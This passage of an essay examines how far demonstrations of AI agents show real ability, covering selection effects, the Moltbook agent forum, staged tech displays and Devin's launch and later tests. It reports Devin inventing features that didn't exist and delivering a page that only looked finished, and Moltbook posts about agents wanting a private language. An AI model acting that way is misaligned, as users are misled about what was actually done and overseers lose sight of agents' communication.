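The viewer who reached 83% after an announced success had become confident about one task. The same calculation shows why that confidence should not extend to general competence. Suppose a program built only for booking travel and a general assistant each book holidays correctly 90% of the time. A success is equally likely with either, so it gives the viewer no reason to think the system is the general assistant, even if the presenter announced the attempt and repeated it a hundred times.

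Agents' abilities vary widely even within one kind of job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents are speeding up the company's own AI research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training. A video of an agent checking a training run would be a poor guide to how well it writes inference software, although the same employee might do both.

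The gap is wider for work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI for its staff to use in their research, and the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, so it's hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

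The evidence on AI's general factor weakens the premise about breadth more than the other premises. Krakauer found that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to score highly on others, so success at a hard task should slightly raise expectations about different tasks. But Krakauer compared average scores over whole benchmarks, and a single run is a much noisier guide to a model's ability than an average over hundreds of questions.

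### What one success can prove

One success refutes the claim that no AI system can do a certain task, however many failures came before it, provided the agent did the work itself. Viewers often can't confirm that it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that the best an agent can do is worth knowing for its own sake. Something that works only under favourable conditions today may soon be common, and governments and companies need time to prepare.

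Sometimes one success in many attempts is enough. A user who can make 100 attempts and easily recognise a good result has an 87% chance of getting one from the weak system in the earlier example. A criminal trying to break into a bank's network needs only one attack to work. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative.

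In these cases the objection defeats the reliability premise and makes selection irrelevant, but it doesn't address breadth, because it shows only that one task is possible. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that when an agent rarely succeeds, a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go. They recommend publishing a success rate, for example per dollar spent, next to the best result.

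### Results that anyone can check

Some successes can be checked without trusting the presenter. A clear recent example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1939.

The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such rule turns x and y into u = x + y² and v = y. Another polynomial rule, x = u − v² and y = v, undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for the original rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that if a polynomial rule's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes it.

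By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that two different starting points end up in the same place, so no rule could send both of them back. Terence Tao, a mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

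Tao's remark about brute force also weakens the selection premise. Suppose a weak system had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the counterexample on each attempt, and people made 10,000 attempts. The chance of any success would be about one in 100,000, so a success would still be very strong evidence that the system was not weak. Selection undermines the evidence only when there are enough attempts for a weak system to plausibly succeed by chance. In the holiday video example, 100 attempts with a 2% chance of success each would produce two successes on average.

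The choice of task matters less here too, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before anyone tried AI on it. But people may still try a model on many open problems and announce only the one it solves. The counterexample alone also doesn't show how much the people using the model contributed to the search.

One visible success says little about the breadth of a model's abilities, particularly because the successes that are easiest to verify come mostly from the areas where AI is strongest. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers there. Success in these areas is excellent evidence of mathematical ability but poor evidence of how the same model would handle work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

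### Many successes

Many successful videos are stronger evidence than one, even when nobody posts the failures. If 100 people try the weak system, the chance of five or more successes is about 5%. Five separate successes would therefore favour the strong system by about 20 to 1, and raise a 10% belief that the system is the strong one to nearly 70%.

But this works only if the viewer knows roughly how many people tried. With 1,000 attempts, the weak system would produce about 20 successes, so five posts would be no evidence. A popular product may have millions of users, so even many posts could come from a system that usually fails.

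Successes on varied tasks are better evidence of general ability than a large number of successes on similar ones. A thousand videos of agents writing code give little information about whether they can transcribe music, which the best models still couldn't do in the 2026 tests for the Remote Labor Index. If many strangers succeed in using agents for unrelated tasks of their own choosing, the choice-of-task and breadth premises become weaker. The reliability premise remains, because the posts don't show how many attempts failed.

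Someone with access to the agent can avoid much of the problem by writing down the next ten jobs they need done, giving the agent all ten, and counting how many it completes successfully. Ten jobs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they are enough to tell a system that nearly always fails from one that nearly always succeeds, at least for that person's work.

### Selection and error in benchmarks

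Benchmarks, the usual alternative to demonstrations, have some of the same faults. Their designers also choose the tasks, and Naam argues that the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut work over the messier work people do in their jobs. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers can train on any task precise enough for a benchmark. They also describe how benchmarks can underestimate an agent's ability, as when a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, stops it from completing a task it could otherwise do.

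Answer keys can be wrong as well. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those, the agents' success rates were significantly higher, and their confidence matched their results better because agents no longer looked overconfident when the key marked their correct answers wrong.

Selection also affects the human completion times that METR uses to measure models' time horizons. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed, much as a collection of videos leaves out failed runs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that taking the failures into account would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%, so the selection made AI look worse compared with people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in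 every version of the analysis.

These faults don't make a selected video better evidence, so all four premises still hold. They weaken the assumption that a benchmark score answers the questions a video leaves open, especially about breadth. But benchmarks count failures, and METR publishes its analysis code and data from its runs, which let outsiders such as ErnestScribbler estimate the size of the errors. Nobody could correct the holiday video in a similar way unless the presenter also released the failed attempts.

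## Moltbook and the problem of telling agents from people

The calculations about the holiday video assume that an AI did the work on screen. Even that is uncertain for written posts, because a person can type anything an agent can. In early 2026, posts on a forum called Moltbook seemed to show AI agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion, and some readers took them as a sign that AGI was close. It soon turned out that people had faked or directed some of the most famous posts. It is still unclear how much of the rest came from agents acting alone.

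### The first week

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, launched Moltbook in the last week of January 2026. It worked like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents were meant to post while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers and connect to their files and messaging apps. OpenClaw had already prompted claims of AGI. One user reported that his agent had acquired a phone number overnight and called him in the morning. He and others suggested that this was essentially AGI, according to 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI*.

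To register an agent, its owner told it to look at the site, then confirmed the new account by posting a code on social media. OpenClaw then ran the agent at intervals of four hours or more. Each time, the model received recent posts, a file describing the agent's personality, and Moltbook's instructions. Its output determined whether the agent posted, commented or did nothing. The instructions also suggested topics, such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life".

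One agent's account soon announced that "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain", and a religion called Crustafarianism developed around it, with five tenets and a holy book. Other accounts declared humanity obsolete or discussed whether they were conscious. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes a post complaining that "the humans are screenshotting us", after which other agents proposed a language that only agents could read.

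Elon Musk called the site the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who had commented on Auto-GPT's limits in 2023, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Moltbook's own count rose from about 30,000 agents on Friday, January 30, to more than 1.5 million the following Monday.

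Karpathy partly retreated within days. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) quotes him conceding that much of the activity was spam and scams, and a lot of it "explicitly prompted and fake". He still thought that a network of so many capable agents, each with its own tools and information, was "simply unprecedented". In *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026), he calls it "a dumpster fire" and advises people not to run such agents on their own computers.

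### What the corrections established

The security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* adds that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI and did not limit how many accounts one person could create. Outsiders could also post as any agent or rewrite existing posts until Moltbook's developers fixed the security flaws that allowed this on February 1.

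The average number of agents per owner is probably misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, said he had got his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those accounts, the other owners had about 30 agents each. Most registered agents also never posted. Platformer counted a little over 124,000 posts when the site claimed 1.5 million agents, or about one post for every twelve agents.

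Wiz established that the 1.5 million figure was useless as a measure of AI activity, and that an account's label was no evidence of who had written its posts. Roytburg reported that Wiz had found the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all", but this can't be inferred from the ownership figures. One person could own 88 agents and leave them all running unattended, or own a single agent and dictate all its posts.

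Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two came from agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps and so had a clear commercial motive. The third showed a post that did not exist. This is good evidence about those three screenshots, but the sample is very small and covers only one theme. Stewart's findings also don't establish whether the two marketers typed the posts or told their agents what to write about.

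According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that the post Karpathy had shared, which called for spaces where humans couldn't watch, "was written by a human pretending to be a bot". In a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), the magazine argued that even the posts bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy". The magazine also quoted "nothing happens without explicit human direction" from Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses.

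Greyling's claim is too strong. People did set up every agent and tell it to join, but an owner who is asleep is not directing what the agent posts. If setting up an agent counted as directing it, no agent could be autonomous, since someone has to start each one. The magazine had a good case that people wrote or directed many of the viral posts, but that is weak evidence about the thousands of posts nobody shared.

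### Li's timing method

Posts reach Moltbook through an API, a channel that programs use to send data to a site. The site receives the finished text with no record of how it was produced. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested the site's security, told Field that this makes the overall share of posts written by people "close to impossible to measure".

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) of Tsinghua University tried to use the timing of posts to measure how much people were prompting the agents. Li reasoned that an agent left alone posts on a schedule, so the gaps between its posts should be fairly even. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make the gaps uneven.

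The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical gap is from the average. Suppose two agents each make five posts, so that each has four gaps:

| Agent | Gaps (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
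| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

Both agents post equally often on average. Li would class A as autonomous and B as under human influence.

The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li excluded the comments, because agents can comment at any time in reply to a mention, and used only posts from the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

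| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

The first two rows add up to the 15.3% of agents that Li classified as autonomous, and the last two add up to the 54.8% classified as under human influence. Both percentages exclude the 82% of agents in the data that posted too rarely to classify.

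Li then searched for the first account to use certain keywords for each of six themes that had gone viral.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Very irregular | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | Human |
| The phrase "my human" | Too few posts | Suggested by the platform |
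| Secret languages | Too few posts | Mixed |

None of the six viral stories began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that they were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li writes in the abstract that four of them came from accounts with irregular timing, but only three did. Li counts hostility to humans as the fourth because such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14% after the site went offline for a few days.

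Even taken at face value, the table is weak evidence that people were behind the viral themes in particular. Only four of the themes' first accounts could be classified, and regular accounts are rare. For four classified accounts picked at random, the chance that none would be regular is 0.847^4, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. The themes' first accounts therefore look much like other accounts on the site.

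The keywords are also very broad. "Awareness" and "existence" count as talk of consciousness, and the post that Li treats as the origin of that theme was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The first account to use a word may have had nothing to do with the posts that people later shared.

### Other reasons for irregular timing

An agent can post irregularly without human help, because it may not post every time it wakes. If it has the same chance q of posting each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups gets 0.71, which Li would call mixed. It would have to post on more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. By this measure, an agent that posts only when it finds something worth answering looks less autonomous than one that posts almost every time it wakes.

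Skipping alone can't push the coefficient above 1, but the site's outage could. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with 40 such gaps and one of 44 hours while Moltbook was offline. The mean gap is about 5 hours and the standard deviation about 6.2, so the coefficient is about 1.25 and the agent would be classed as irregular. An owner who switches off the computer at weekends would have the same effect. Li's description of the calculation mentions removing gaps shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the outage.

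Regular timing does not prove autonomy. Li accepts that an owner could schedule prompts every four hours. An owner could also write a personality file that makes the agent promote a cryptocurrency each time it runs, and the posts would still be regularly timed.

If timing detects human influence, it should agree with other signs of that influence. Li found that timing had no significant association with promotional or forced-sounding content, or with the kind of social media account that owned the agent. Li attributes this to the signals capturing different kinds of human involvement, which is possible, since people can prompt irregularly without advertising anything. But in the discussion section, Li still describes timing, content and ownership as converging, apparently a leftover from an earlier version. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure with a lot of help from AI tools,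 and warns that errors may remain.

The outage is therefore the main test. When Moltbook came back on February 3, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that people operate the irregular accounts.

The 36.9% differs from the study's overall figure for irregular accounts, which is 54.8%, but matches an older classification still in the methods section, based on 7,807 accounts with at least three posts over a shorter period. In that version, 27.0% of accounts were irregular and 9.8% very irregular. If the 87.7% also comes from the older version, the comparison is fair but tests a classification that Li has since replaced. If it comes from the new one, it should be compared with 54.8%, and the difference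 shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

A difference of 33 points would still be large, but it may not reflect human prompting. Every agent needed its owner to log it in again, including those that had always run by themselves, so the first to return were those whose owners were paying attention. Accounts that posted before the outage and returned straight after it also had a very long gap in their records, which could by itself make their posting irregular. In a separate analysis of shorter periods, Li found the highest share of autonomous accounts, 47.9%, in the burst after the restart. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that accounts prompted by people led the return, but it would be expected if the long gap had distorted the main figures.

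Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li reports 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, when the site should have been offline.

Li's most convincing result comes from those four accounts and doesn't depend on agents' schedules. The accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart. By far the most likely explanation is a single operator running a script. Precise timing is therefore evidence of a person behind these accounts, although Li treats regular timing as a sign of autonomy elsewhere in the study.

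Li set out to disprove the Network Contagion Research Institute's judgement that the authorship of Moltbook's posts was "fundamentally ambiguous". The institute's view still seems closer to the truth, because the 15.3% and 54.8% figures describe how regularly accounts posted, and nobody has checked them against accounts whose owners' involvement is known. The best evidence would be logs from the owners' computers, which record any prompts.

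### Three claims about who wrote the posts

People who called Moltbook fake often treated three possibilities as one, though they have different implications for AI. Stewart told Huamani that the site probably contained all three.

One possible explanation for the posts is that people wrote them, in which case they are no evidence about AI. MIT Technology Review reported that a person wrote the post Karpathy shared. O'Reilly showed how easy impersonation was by tricking Grok, xAI's chatbot, into verifying a Moltbook account that O'Reilly controlled.

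The second possibility is that an agent wrote the post at a person's request. Daily Dot describes a user who published screenshots of himself telling his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Such a post shows that a model can write in a requested style on a requested theme, which chatbots had been able to do for years, but it is not evidence of autonomy.

Some posts were not individually prompted but were not really independent either, because Moltbook itself encouraged them. Its instructions, worded by a person, told agents to "share something you helped your human with today". Before the outage, 17.2% of posts used phrases such as "my human", which could easily pass for slang that the agents had developed among themselves.

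The third possibility is that agents chose the subject and wrote the posts without any such request. Some surely did, since thousands of them were running on a schedule with instructions to look around and join in. This would show some autonomy, because the agent reads, picks a topic and publishes without anyone's approval. It would still be weak evidence of general competence, because writing a forum post is one kind of task, and language models are trained on an enormous number of forum posts. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that an agent sent to Moltbook will produce something like "a Reddit comment with AI tropes", because its training data includes both Reddit and science fiction about AI.

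Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the posts about secret languages with a Facebook experiment in which two chatbots learned by trial and error to bargain over books, hats and balls. Nothing rewarded the chatbots for keeping to normal English, so they drifted into a shorthand that helped them bargain, in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Moltbook's agents wrote about wanting a private language in plain English on a public website. They were not being trained while they posted, so they had no comparable way to discover that such a language was useful.

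Even if agents had written every viral post unprompted, Moltbook would not have been good evidence of AGI. Whether agents or people wrote the posts matters more for judging autonomy, and for safety, because an agent with access to someone's files could do damage even if it were only imitating a film plot. The ELIZA effect makes it easy to confuse these questions.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests asking about the causes and effects of what an agent writes, rather than whether the agent "really" means it. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, one can ask whether it has been working on such a site and whether it does anything differently afterwards. A post that fails both tests is just text, whether an agent or a person wrote it. By the same reasoning, the website that one agent reportedly built for Crustafarianism is better evidence of competence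 than anything the religion's followers posted, although it isn't clear how much the agent's owner helped.

### What the agents did with one another

Some of the interaction between bots was still real. Kahn explains that when one bot posts about consciousness, the post becomes part of the input of every bot that reads it, which makes further posts on the subject more likely. A few prompts from people could therefore start a wave of posts that nobody had individually requested, and the wave as a whole would be neither entirely human nor entirely spontaneous.

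Conversations were usually short, though. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a working paper by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, covers the site's first three and a half days, before the four scripted accounts flooded it. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and over a third of messages were exact copies of a few viral templates. As in human networks, a few accounts did most of the posting, and short chains of contacts linked most agents. Holtz points out that many kinds of network have these features, so they don't show that the agents were socialising as people do. He also could not verify that agents had written everything in the data.

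Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first only about 1% of the time, compared with typically 20–30% in human social networks. In 86% of cases, an agent's first contact with another was a comment on a new post that few others had noticed, which suggests that agents mostly responded to whatever the site showed them. Removing the four scripted accounts barely changed either result. Some of this may be due to the design of the harness rather than the models, because an agent that wakes every few hours to a fresh list of posts has little occasion to return to an old conversation.

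Li also claims that human influence faded within about two replies, but the main evidence is that posts averaged about 110 words and replies to replies about 20. The decline in length was nearly the same in threads that Li attributed to autonomous agents, so it probably reflects only that replies are shorter than posts.

Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the agents' social behaviour. Karpathy was right that nobody had connected so many capable agents before, but the agents mostly produced brief, unanswered comments. A group of agents would give much better evidence of general competence by completing varied work together than by talking about it.

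## How demonstrations are shared and reported

Many people who heard about Moltbook never visited it. They saw a screenshot, or a news story about one, that left out most of the clues to who had written the post. Demonstrations of real agents lose information in much the same way, even when nobody has faked anything.

### Experiments and displays

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from public displays. People run an experiment because they don't know what will happen, so it can fail, whereas they arrange a display to succeed because it is meant to show something they already believe. An article in Europhysics News (2023) describes physics demonstrations of this kind, where the physicists already know what the result should be. If they get a different one, they assume there was a mistake and repeat the demonstration until it comes out right. This misleads nobody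 as long as the audience knows that the physics isn't in doubt, but a display can mislead people who take it for an experiment.

One of Collins's examples was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved used nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks. In July 1984 the board drove a diesel train into a flask at 100 miles an hour, and millions of people saw on television that the flask survived. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, saying that if people weren't convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Specialists noticed two things that viewers had no reason to look for. The track stopped at the point of impact, so no rail could pierce the flask. The wagon under the flask had no wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

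That December, two American government agencies crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720, with 75 dummies in place of passengers, to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. The aircraft burned on camera, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. But a steel pylon had entered an engine and made the crash more violent than planned, and specialists thought some passengers could have escaped the fire. The public read too much into both the earlier success and this failure. In a video of an agent, the equivalent of the missing wheels might be a password that someone entered beforehand, or a website chosen because it has no CAPTCHA.

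Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for the way technical questions look simpler to people further away from them. Early in the 1991 Gulf War, officials reported that American Patriot missiles had destroyed every Iraqi Scud missile they engaged. As government agencies checked more carefully, the estimate fell to 60%, then to 25% "with confidence" and 9% "with complete confidence", and finally to one Scud in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Collins and Pinch warn that the low figures count only the Scuds investigators could be sure about, so the Patriots may have destroyed more. Similarly, discrediting a demonstration of an AI agent's ability removes evidence for that ability without providing evidence against it.

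### Software on stage

Software companies have long treated demonstrations as displays. *Demo or Die* (Wagner and Capucciati, 1996), by two designers at SunSoft, describes the demonstration they built for the company's NEO software as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product".

The sociologist Claude Rosental watched this kind of marketing at a one-day investment conference in Jerusalem in 2020, which had more than 23,000 registered participants. His account appears in *Tech*, a collection edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023). One company showed a Wi-Fi box that also worked as a radar and could detect when an elderly person fell. An actor playing an 80-year-old called John walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over. Screens showed the system registering the fall, alerting John's son and calling an ambulance, which the presenter cancelled. The live part took just over three minutes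 of a presentation that lasted almost eleven.

The audience saw one planned fall and one correct alarm. Before relying on the box, a family would want to know how often it missed a real fall and how often it called an ambulance when nobody had fallen. The presenter also said the radar could count people and tell them from animals, but the live demonstration showed neither.

Wally Smith, who studies how people interact with computers, calls such performances a "theatre of use", because the presenter acts out a situation in which someone would use the product. This lets the presenter make the product look better than it is, for example by simulating a function that isn't ready or keeping to the one route through the program that is known to work.

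Rosental found that nearly everyone at the conference benefited from the demonstrations. Start-ups wanted money and customers, politicians wanted to be associated with progress, and journalists needed striking pictures and a sense that something had happened. The organiser had invested in start-ups on show. Outside investors had the best reason to ask about failures, because they could lose money on a product that didn't work.

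Some public events are still real tests. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, in a match that Eckel and colleagues describe as an AI demonstration presented as a competition. DeepMind chose the game but didn't control Lee, who was trying to win. A display can also be informative when it goes wrong, because the presenter didn't want that to happen. In 2019 a metal ball smashed the supposedly bullet-proof glass of Tesla's new truck on stage.

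### How promises attract money and attention

Sociologists who study expectations argue that promises about a technology can change how it develops. A bold promise attracts money and staff, which makes success more likely, and it makes rivals and governments think they have to hurry. Exaggeration can therefore help a technology even if the first product is disappointing.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, examined how this happened with ChatGPT. Jascha Bareis, of the University of Fribourg, gathered three kinds of material: the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent figures, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates; and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024, selected by hand from 866 search results. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and stories, and found four that together made up the hype:

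- Chatbots know things. ChatGPT's early web page invited people to "Ask me anything", although the program could not then look anything up.
- Chatbots are uncanny. The best-known example is a conversation published by the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.
- Technology companies are at war with one another.
- AI will bring either salvation or an apocalypse.

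The war metaphors came more from the newspaper than from the companies, so journalists were adding drama of their own. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the *Times* that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race".

The study describes how people talked about chatbots, but it covers only one newspaper and didn't measure what readers believed. Bareis defines hype as a promise that is "exaggerated and implausible". Whether a promise fits that definition depends on what the technology can do, which can't be judged from publicity alone. Bareis simply asserts that language models are not designed for logic, which looks doubtful now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

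### From run to headline

An agent's run usually passes through several hands before it becomes a headline.

| Step | What is lost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a run | Failed attempts, and tasks that didn't work | The presenter, whose agent looks reliable |
| Editing | Waiting, dead ends and help from a person | The presenter, whose agent looks fast and independent |
| Captioning | The exact task and the conditions | The company or influencer, who gets a stronger claim |
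| Reposting | The original wording, and any later correction | The account that reposts it, and the platform that sells advertising |
| Reporting | Details that a reporter has no time or access to check | The outlet, which gets readers, and the company, which gets publicity |

Suppose an agent books a holiday on its ninth attempt. The run takes 40 minutes, and the user has to type in a card's security code. The user posts a 90-second video captioned "My agent booked my whole holiday". Someone reposts it with the comment "AI can now do a travel agent's job", and a news site publishes an article on whether travel agents have a future. Each person has made the claim only a little stronger, and the last two may not know about the eight failed attempts.

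The first step creates the selection problem, and the later steps make it harder to notice. A viewer of the original video might ask how many attempts there were, but someone who reads only the headline doesn't know that the story began with a single run.

Influencers have mixed incentives. Jordan Gowanlock, also writing in Eckel and colleagues' collection, describes YouTubers who review computer hardware. They sometimes do little more than repeat a manufacturer's press material, but they also sometimes refuse to recommend a product. The most expensive products reliably attract the most viewers, and some reviewers have gone on to work for manufacturers. People who make videos about AI agents probably face similar pressures. Exposing a famous product's flaws also attracts viewers, so critical videos need checking too.

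### Shakey and the "electronic person"

Exaggerated reports of AI are much older than social media. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person". Shakey, as the name is usually spelled, was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and one of the first that could plan its own actions. When told to push a block off a platform, it could work out that it first had to move a ramp into place and roll up it.

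Shakey worked in rooms that the researchers had prepared, with plain walls and large, simply shaped blocks. A separate computer did most of the calculation, often very slowly. Shakey was an important piece of research, and a route-finding method from the project is still widely used. But calling it an "electronic person" suggested that it could cope with the world outside those rooms, which none of its runs had shown.

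The article also quoted Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The line about reading Shakespeare and greasing a car, which Scientific American repeated, comes from the same passage. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him. Without a recording of the interview, readers can't tell who was right.

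People have nevertheless used the prediction for decades as proof that early AI researchers were overconfident. The quotation first made AI look closer than it was and later made its researchers look foolish, and both times most people who repeated it left out the dispute. Minsky may well have said something similar, but a prediction that its author acknowledged would be better evidence that the field was overconfident.

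### Devin's launch

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent with its own web browser, code editor and command line, and users gave it work by sending messages. According to Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), Cognition had raised $21 million from well-known investors. One launch video showed Devin apparently completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork without help. Only a select group could use Devin at first, so most people who shared the video could not test it themselves.

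In April, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video in detail. The client had asked for instructions for running an image-recognition program on Amazon's cloud service, but Devin instead got the program running and produced sample results. Some of the errors it fixed were in files it had created. Times on the screen suggested that the work had taken many hours, while Brown did the job in well under an hour.

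The editing hid how long the work took, and the caption obscured the difference between the request and the result. Brown could discover this only because the original job advertisement was public and the video still showed clock times, which more careful editing would have removed.

At the launch, Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in public software projects. That was about three times the rate of earlier systems, but anyone who gave it as much weight as the video would have expected Devin to fail most of the time.

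### Answer.AI's 20 tasks

Three members of Answer.AI, a small research company, tried Devin on their own work for a month and published the results in January 2025. The first task was to copy data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through the necessary settings and produced a working script. A colleague then had it build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, and gave it all the instructions by phone.

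After two successes in two attempts, the team could have stopped and published an honest, enthusiastic report, but they went on to 20 tasks.

| Kind of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **14** |

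Several failures would have been easy to miss in a video. When Answer.AI asked for a simple visual theme for a website, Devin supplied a page that looked right, but the theme did nothing and the colours were the defaults. The team also asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. The team counted the result as inconclusive because the task was impossible, although a good engineer would have told them it couldn't be done.

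The team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, which concerned them even more than the low success rate.

Devin succeeded at three of the 20 tasks, or 15%, which is close to its SWE-bench score. The similarity means little, because the tasks were different and there were so few of them. Even if they had been a random sample of programming work, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 38%. They were not a random sample, and at least six of the failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two programming tools with close ties to Answer.AI. A team member said that Devin struggled with the company's internal tools despite having plenty of documentation. Other companies might have had better results, though most also have unusual tools of their own.

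The test then went through the same steps of sharing and reporting as the launch video it responded to. In *Blame Devin*, an article for Futurism, Tangermann reported that researchers had found Devin "astonishingly bad at its job". Tangermann gave the full count of successes and failures, which most reports of the launch video could not do. But the article's opening presented one team's experience with 20 tasks as a general verdict on the product.

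Bad experiences can also be reported selectively. *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, by a Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents, begins with the author seeing Answer.AI's post at the top of their social media feed. The post "immediately resonated" because the author had been trying Devin too. Someone whose own trial had gone smoothly might have scrolled past. Reports that follow a popular complaint are therefore weaker confirmation than the same number of independent reports.

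A few weeks before Answer.AI, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI found much the same. The engineer's *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin fully succeeded at one of ten tasks, the simplest, and partly succeeded at another, at a total cost of $212. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns. By then the engineer was paying $500 a month for it to work on personal projects. Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complicated, and a person had to finish what it started, but it was always available and could work on several things at once. An agent that fails at most tasks can still be worth paying for if its user can easily tell which results to keep.

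### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

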